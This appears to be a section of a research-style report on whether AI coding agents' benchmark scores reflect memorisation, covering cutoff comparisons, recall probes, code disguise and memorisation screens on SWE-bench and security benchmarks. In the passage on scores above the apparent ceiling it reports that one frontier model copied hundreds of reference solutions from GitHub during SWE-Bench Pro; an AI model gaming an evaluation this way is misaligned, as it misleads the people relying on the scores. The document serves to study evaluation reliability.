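*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a computer security benchmark, provides the largest cutoff comparison for agents outside ordinary repository tasks. Agents were given a codebase and a description of a known vulnerability, and had to write an input that crashed the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. The benchmark has 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects, made public between January 2017 and April 2025.

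| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Tasks after cutoff | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 12.5% | 88 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% | 142 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 7.7% | 8.0% | 113 | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% | 2.8% | 142 | 0.77 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but low scores make a fall hard to detect. The 95% interval for Claude's change runs from about −6.5 to +7.7 points, so the test could have missed even a halving of its success rate. GPT-4.1's rate fell by about 40%, and even that was not significant (p = 0.13).

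CyberGym's descriptions may also make recall harder, because GPT-4.1 wrote them by rewording developers' notes. The team collected the 139 newest vulnerabilities separately from the other 1,368. For GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, those 139 are almost the same set as the vulnerabilities from after the training cutoff, so a difference between the two collections could hide a score drop at the cutoff or be mistaken for one.

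Agents in *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) did a similar task with Linux kernel bugs and had much higher success rates. The rate fell from 48.3% before the cutoff to 45.2% after it at one model setting, and from 58.6% to 52.4% at another. The percentages are consistent with 58 earlier bugs and 42 later ones. With groups that small, each difference has a standard error of about 10 points, so the results are compatible with either no fall or a fall of 20 points.

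Other security benchmarks have even fewer recent tasks. *SEC-bench* (2025) compared 15 tasks from before the cutoff with 15 from after it. GPT-4o repaired one more vulnerability in the later set than in the earlier one, and Claude 3 Haiku repaired one fewer, a difference of 6.7 percentage points in each case. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) had 16 results from after the models' cutoffs in each test setting, but they covered only three vulnerabilities. The paper does not report a before-and-after rate because it would have counted the same few vulnerabilities repeatedly.

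## Checking a drop against direct signs of exposure

Most before-and-after comparisons of agents include too few recent tasks to show whether a model remembers old ones, but a tester can also question the model about the old tasks directly. If the model can write out a fix or name a file that it was not shown during the test, it probably learned something about that task or project in training. These tests do not require fresh tasks, although fresh tasks are a useful control for several of them.

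### Asking models to recite the fix

For its February 2026 analysis, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns, it could change its questions, the tested model's instructions and the opening words of that model's answer. A judge model rated how much new detail about the task each answer contained, from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and OpenAI reviewed its published examples by hand.

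Gemini reproduced a fix from the least information. Given only the identifier of a Django task about usernames that end in a newline, it produced the old pattern, the corrected pattern and the line numbers of the change. A good programmer could work out the correction from the issue, but not the line numbers.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from an Astropy file word for word, along with the four lines of code below it. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in Astropy's public code before the fix. A model that knew the old file could have quoted them without seeing the patch or the benchmark.

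On a Django login task, GPT-5.2's answer was less exact than OpenAI suggests. The model recalled the new condition correctly but put it above the line that looks up usernames stored under a custom field name, where it would reject valid users on sites with such a field. The gold patch puts the condition below that line. An agent with this memory would have a strong hint but would still need to get the details right.

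OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks each model recalled, so we cannot use its examples to work out how many points of a score depend on recall. It ran the same probe on SWE-Bench Pro, where strong cases were much rarer and no model produced a complete gold patch. However, Pro's patches tend to be longer, which makes them harder to reproduce exactly.

Chen and colleagues counted the tasks that showed signs of exposure. Human experts split each issue into pieces and revealed them to the model over successive rounds, starting with the task's identifier and a few details. After each round, the experts checked whether the model's answer contained correct information they had not yet revealed. Every model showed clear signs of exposure on more than 65% of Verified tasks and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

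The 65% includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which it could sometimes infer from the issue. The researchers did not repeat the test on fresh tasks, so we don't know how often a model can do this by inference alone. The 18% is harder to explain by inference, but some fixes are short enough to guess.

Complete recall of 18% of the tasks would add less than 18 points to a score, because the model could solve many of them anyway. If it would have solved 60% of those 90 tasks without recall, recall would add at most 36 more solved tasks, or about 7 points.

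### Guessing the file from the issue

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested recall on a smaller part of the task, naming one file that needed editing. They gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models a repository's name and an issue's text, but no code or list of files. An answer counted as correct if the gold patch changed the named file.

The researchers repeated the test on other SWE-bench tasks, on newer issues from the same repositories, and on issues from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. They also calculated the results after excluding issues that mentioned a file path or an import statement. The table shows the ten models' average results, in percent, based on the paper's charts.

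| Source of the issues | Number of issues | Correct file, all issues | Correct file, no path or import in the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 63.5 | 56.8 |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 217 | 50.0 | 39.0 |
| Seven other Python projects | 245 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| Eleven C# projects | 75 | 25.1 | 12.1 |

(The paper's text gives a range of 50–68% for the newer issues, but its chart shows 43–59%.)

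The best model, o3, named the right file for 76% of the Verified tasks and 59% of the newer issues. Human screening of Verified cannot explain much of this gap, because the models did almost as well on SWE-bench tasks outside Verified. On those tasks, they averaged 13.5 points higher than on the newer issues, which come from the same projects. This is consistent with the models having memorised older issues and their fixes.

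Part of the gap may arise because the newer issues come from a different mix of the 12 projects or are harder to trace to a file. However, most of the newer issues are known only to date from after SWE-bench was collected, so some may be older than the models' training cutoffs. If the models had seen those too, the effect of exposure would be larger than the gap suggests.

Liang and colleagues also conclude that the models are biased towards SWE-bench's 12 repositories, but their chart gives little support for this. On newer issues, the models did no better in those repositories than in the seven other projects. The models may know all these projects well, since all are popular.

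In a second test, the researchers removed the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to write them again. They measured the share of five-token sequences in each answer that also appeared in the gold patch's version of the function. For Claude Opus 4, the overlap was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same repositories and 13.9% in the other Python projects.

A corrected function usually shares much of its code with the old one, so a model can score well here by remembering code from before the fix. When the researchers compared the answers with both versions, the Claude models' overlap with the corrected code on Verified was only a few points higher than with the faulty code. Most of the 34.9% is therefore not evidence that Opus 4 remembered the fixes.

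In a third test, the researchers gave models the lines just before each change and asked them to continue. Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some of these matches may be guesses, since a passage can be a single line, and the researchers report no figures for newer tasks to compare against.

### What a list of files changes

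Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar file-guessing test with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They gave the model the issue, sometimes with a list of every file in the repository, but never the files' contents. For comparison, they used 500 issues from five other Python projects in the BeetleBox dataset, and SWE-rebench tasks from January and September 2025.

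The table gives Claude 3.7's results in percent. "Any" means the answer included at least one file from the gold patch, and "all" means it included every file in the patch.

| Source of the issues | Any, issue only | Any, with file list | All, issue only | All, with file list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.0 | 82.4 | 63.2 | 73.0 |
| BeetleBox | 44.6 | 59.8 | 12.0 | 17.6 |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 38.5 | 81.7 | 19.3 | 44.0 |
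| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 8.0 | 22.0 |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise the large gaps in the "all" columns, but those gaps partly reflect how many files each fix changes. A model that finds one file may still fail a task that requires four. The "any" columns avoid most of this problem, although a fix that changes more files also gives the model more chances to name one of them.

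Given only the issue, Claude 3.7 found a correct file for 71.0% of the Verified tasks and 38.5% of the January ones, but it did almost equally well on both when it also had the file list. So the January issues must have contained enough information to identify a file once the model had the names. Without the list, the model had to rely on what it had already learned about the project's files, and it had learned much more about the files in Verified.

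That knowledge could come from remembering the tasks or from general familiarity with the repositories. This study can't distinguish the two because it does not include new issues from Verified's own projects. Liang and colleagues did test such issues, and found that Claude 3.7 named the right file for 68% of the Verified tasks and 46% of newer issues in the same repositories, which points towards memorisation of older issues.

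The same model's resolved rate was 20 points lower on SWE-bench-Live tasks from familiar repositories than on Verified. Remembering the old tasks probably contributed to that drop, but the file-guessing results don't show how much. An agent can search the code for the right file, so knowing it in advance may save time without changing whether the agent solves the task.

### Hiding the familiar names

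Chen and colleagues disguised the code to measure the effect on complete repairs, as they did when comparing GPT-5.4-mini on old and fresh tasks. The disguise also lowered GPT-5.1's score on Verified from 44.6% to 36.2%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 56.7% to 42.3%, but they tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so its larger drop does not show that it depends more on memory than the other models.

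The researchers tested each change separately on three models. Renaming files, classes and functions had the largest effect on all three, lowering their scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Reordering the code lowered scores by at most 3.4 points, and rewriting the code near the bug lowered them by at most 2.8.

The agents also had to search more. With the full disguise, GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions on Verified but only 8% more on fresh tasks. More than four-fifths of the extra actions on Verified went into exploring the code rather than editing or testing it. One would expect this if the model were already familiar with the layout of the older repositories.

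However, good names help a programmer even in an unfamiliar project. `QuerySet` describes a class that handles database queries better than `LedgerSuite` does. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4-mini questions about three projects outside SWE-bench, the disguise lowered its average score from 70.4 to 65.7. The model may have known those projects too, but the result shows that disguising a project can lower scores outside the benchmark as well.

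The loss may also depend on how thoroughly the agent works. Chen and colleagues measured GPT-5.4-mini at 46.8% on the undisguised Verified tasks, while Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard lists it at 73.0% with the same type of harness. A setup that raises the model's score on the undisguised tasks might also reduce its loss when the names change.

### Scores above the apparent ceiling

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores because of both recall and faulty tests. It had audited 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found. OpenAI judged that 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly.

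If those 82 tasks were unsolvable and all the others solvable, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The 362 tasks outside the audit are probably solvable, since o3 solved them consistently. Yet by 1 September 2026, Vals AI had recorded seven models at 95% to 97%, and 16 models had passed 83.6%.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 97.0%, so it solved 485 tasks and failed 15. Even if all 15 failures were among the 82 flawed tasks, it passed the other 67. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, so it passed at least 57 of the flawed tasks.

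The tasks seem unlikely to have been repaired. Vals AI describes its tasks as the 500 that OpenAI released in August 2024 and mentions no repairs. Epoch AI, whose SWE-bench Verified page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", leaves out 16 tasks, which is different from correcting them.

Chance alone cannot explain 67 passes on the 82 flawed tasks. A model with a 50% chance of passing each task would pass about 41 on average and would be extraordinarily unlikely to pass 67. The models must have had a high chance of meeting the hidden requirements, whether by skill, prior knowledge or access to the answers.

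Better programmers could pass the tests fairly on some of the flawed tasks. OpenAI found that about 26 of these tasks had tests for behaviour that the issue did not mention. In one SymPy task, the issue describes one missing answer from a function, but the tests also cover two other faults in that function. A thorough agent might notice and fix those too.

About 49 other tasks have tests that require a particular implementation. For example, a Pylint task requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. The tests also import the function `get_visibility` from the same file, so a model that followed this naming pattern might choose the right name. It would still have to put the function in the right file and make it behave as the tests require.

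The remaining seven flawed tasks had miscellaneous problems. Even if Opus 5 was thorough enough to pass all seven and all 26 tasks with tests for unmentioned behaviour, it would still have passed at least 34 of the 49 tasks that require a particular implementation. Knowing project conventions might explain some of those passes, but good guesses seem unlikely to explain all 34.

Repository familiarity more plausibly explains many of them. Later versions of a project contain the names that its tests require, so a model can produce them without having memorised the benchmark task. GPT-5.2 used such knowledge on the Django task that required an `edit_only` parameter. It also wrote in its reasoning that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. This may be a sign of familiarity with the format, unless its instructions had mentioned the tests.

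The agents may also have found answers during the test. Vals AI ran them in isolated cloud sandboxes but does not state in its description of the method whether they could reach the web or later project history. On SWE-Bench Pro, one frontier model with internet access copied hundreds of reference solutions from GitHub. Similar copying here would inflate the scores even if the models had memorised nothing.

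OpenAI's audit may also have been too strict, since "extremely difficult" does not mean impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, although its overall score was well below 83.6%. An outsider could investigate further by checking which models passed which flawed tasks and reading their attempts, but OpenAI did not release its labels for individual tasks (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

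Scores above the 83.6% ceiling are good evidence that the best models can meet requirements the issues don't state. They are weaker evidence of memorisation, and they don't show that the models' developers targeted the benchmark. A score below the ceiling isn't evidence that a model is uncontaminated either, as GPT-5.2's 31 passes show.

Weak tests can also inflate scores. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to Verified and regraded leading agents' patches. Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent fell from 74.4% to 58.0%, and GPT-5.2 from 71.8% to 56.8%. Some agents lost less, so the ranking changed.

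Losses of 15 or 16 points are larger than most of the drops between Verified and SWE-rebench's February 2026 tasks. A fresh set with more thorough tests could therefore produce a substantial drop even if the model had memorized nothing. To rule this out, a tester would have to apply equally thorough tests to both sets.

### Rewording the old issues

Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of rewording on its own. They had a language model reorder and paraphrase each Verified issue and remove unimportant details. A second model checked that nothing important was missing, and a human engineer reviewed the result.

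As with GPT-5.4-mini, the new wording made no difference to GPT-5.1's score. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score fell from 72.8% to 70.8%, which was not statistically significant, though the model took a third more actions. Recognising the exact words of the issue seems to matter little for these models.

This kind of rewording is a weak test of format familiarity, because the new text is still a careful bug report with all the necessary information. A stronger test would rewrite the report as the kind of request a developer might type to a coding assistant. *Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2025) alters benchmark tasks in this way to make them more realistic.

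A drop on such requests could also occur because vague instructions are harder to follow. In the SymPy task about `kernS`, the original issue gives the failing input and the error message. If a user wrote only that `kernS` crashes on some fractions, the agent would first have to find a fraction that triggers the bug. Other short requests could leave out something the tests require, so that a previously fair task becomes impossible.

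Testers can better separate these effects by writing two new versions of each issue. The first would keep all the information but use the style of a chat message, and the second would also remove some details. A drop on the first version would suggest that the model depends on the usual format. A further drop on the second would show how much the missing information lowers the score.

Even the first version needs a comparison between models, because some models may be worse at following informal requests. Suppose two models score 75% on the original issues, but one scores 73% and the other 62% on the chat versions. The second model's larger drop would make it more likely that it was trained narrowly on bug reports. The tester could then give both models informal requests for other kinds of work, to check whether the second struggles with informal requests in general.

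### Memorisation screens by developers

Developers can compare a model's patches with the gold patches and exclude tasks with suspicious matches from the score. *Benchmark Contamination* describes how Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview. A version of Claude estimated the probability that each patch was memorised. Copied code and distinctive comments raised the estimate, while similarities that any competent solution would share did not.

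Anthropic reported that removing tasks with a memorisation probability of 0.7 or more cut 8% to 15% of the problems from three SWE-bench benchmarks and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. To make the comparison fair, Anthropic removed a task from every model's score if it looked memorised for any one of them.

Anthropic gave fewer details when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The release's footnote, quoted in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, says that the screens flagged some SWE-bench problems but that Opus 4.7's improvement over Opus 4.6 "holds" without them. Anthropic did not identify the flagged tasks or give the score without them. Natural 20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* lists the reported SWE-bench Verified scores as 87.6% for Opus 4.7 and 80.8% for Opus 4.6.

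A lead can hold even if both models memorised many tasks. Those scores correspond to 438 and 404 tasks solved out of 500. Suppose both models had memorised and solved the same 50 tasks. Without those tasks, they would score 86.2% and 78.7%, and the newer model's lead would grow from 6.8 to 7.6 points. The footnote is therefore evidence about the difference between two Claude models, but not about how either would do on fresh tasks.

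A screen can also miss memorised solutions. In *anthropic-error*, GitHub user kmdupr33 wrote a simulation of two models meant to resemble Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The older model solves about 80% of the tasks, and the newer one solves half of the rest. Each of these extra solutions has a raised memorisation score, but often one below 0.7. With these settings, removing every task that scores 0.7 or higher would only cut the newer model's lead from 10 points to about 4.5, even though the whole lead came with signs of memorisation.

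The simulation shows only what could have happened. It would remove about 28% of the tasks at that threshold, far more than Anthropic's screen removed. To find out how many memorised solutions a screen misses, a developer could train a model on some gold patches and check how many of the model's copied repairs the screen catches.

According to Ganhotra, OpenAI noted when it launched GPT-5.5 that labs had seen evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro. Scale Labs compared agents' submissions with the reference solutions for SWE Atlas's refactoring and test-writing tasks and found no clear evidence of leaked solutions. The comparison did not cover the codebase questions on which MiniMax M2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did poorly.

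### Combining the evidence

Direct signs are most useful when they distinguish between possible causes that would produce the same drop. The table assumes the tester has matched the two sets of tasks for difficulty and quality and used the same setup for both.

| Drop on fresh tasks | Direct signs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar in old and new repositories | The model recites old patches, and guesses files much better for old issues than for new ones in the same projects | Task memorisation |
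| Mainly in new repositories | The model guesses files well even for new issues in the old projects, and disguising those projects lowers its score | Repository familiarity |
| Small or absent | Little recall, but a larger loss than comparable models when the form of the task changes | Format familiarity, possibly from targeting |
| Similar in old and new repositories | Little recall and no loss from disguising the code | A remaining difference in difficulty, grading or setup |

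A model can fit more than one row. For example, disguising the code removed only part of GPT-5.4-mini's drop, and harder or faulty tasks may explain much of the rest. Even if a tester finds that a model recalls some patches, memorisation may account for only part of the drop.

None of these combinations proves environment targeting. Even the pattern in the third row could result from honest training on bug reports. Evidence of targeting has to come from information about the developer's choices, such as records showing that it selected training environments because they resembled Verified.

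A model reciting a patch is poor evidence of intent because the fixes are public. Once Django's developers merge a fix, it appears in later copies of Django, and a model trained on those copies can learn it without any benchmark data. Recalling a fix from a task identifier is more suspicious, but SWE-bench's identifiers contain GitHub pull request numbers, so the model may have learned the connection from GitHub.

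Benchmark tasks can end up in a model's training data without its developer targeting the benchmark. Prathifkumar and colleagues cite an analysis that found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks in the training data of StarCoder, an open code model, largely because that data included GitHub issues. StarCoder came out in May 2023, several months before SWE-bench, so its developers could not have been aiming at the benchmark. A developer that did want to target Verified could avoid leaving this kind of evidence by removing the benchmark's own tasks from its training data and training on close imitations.
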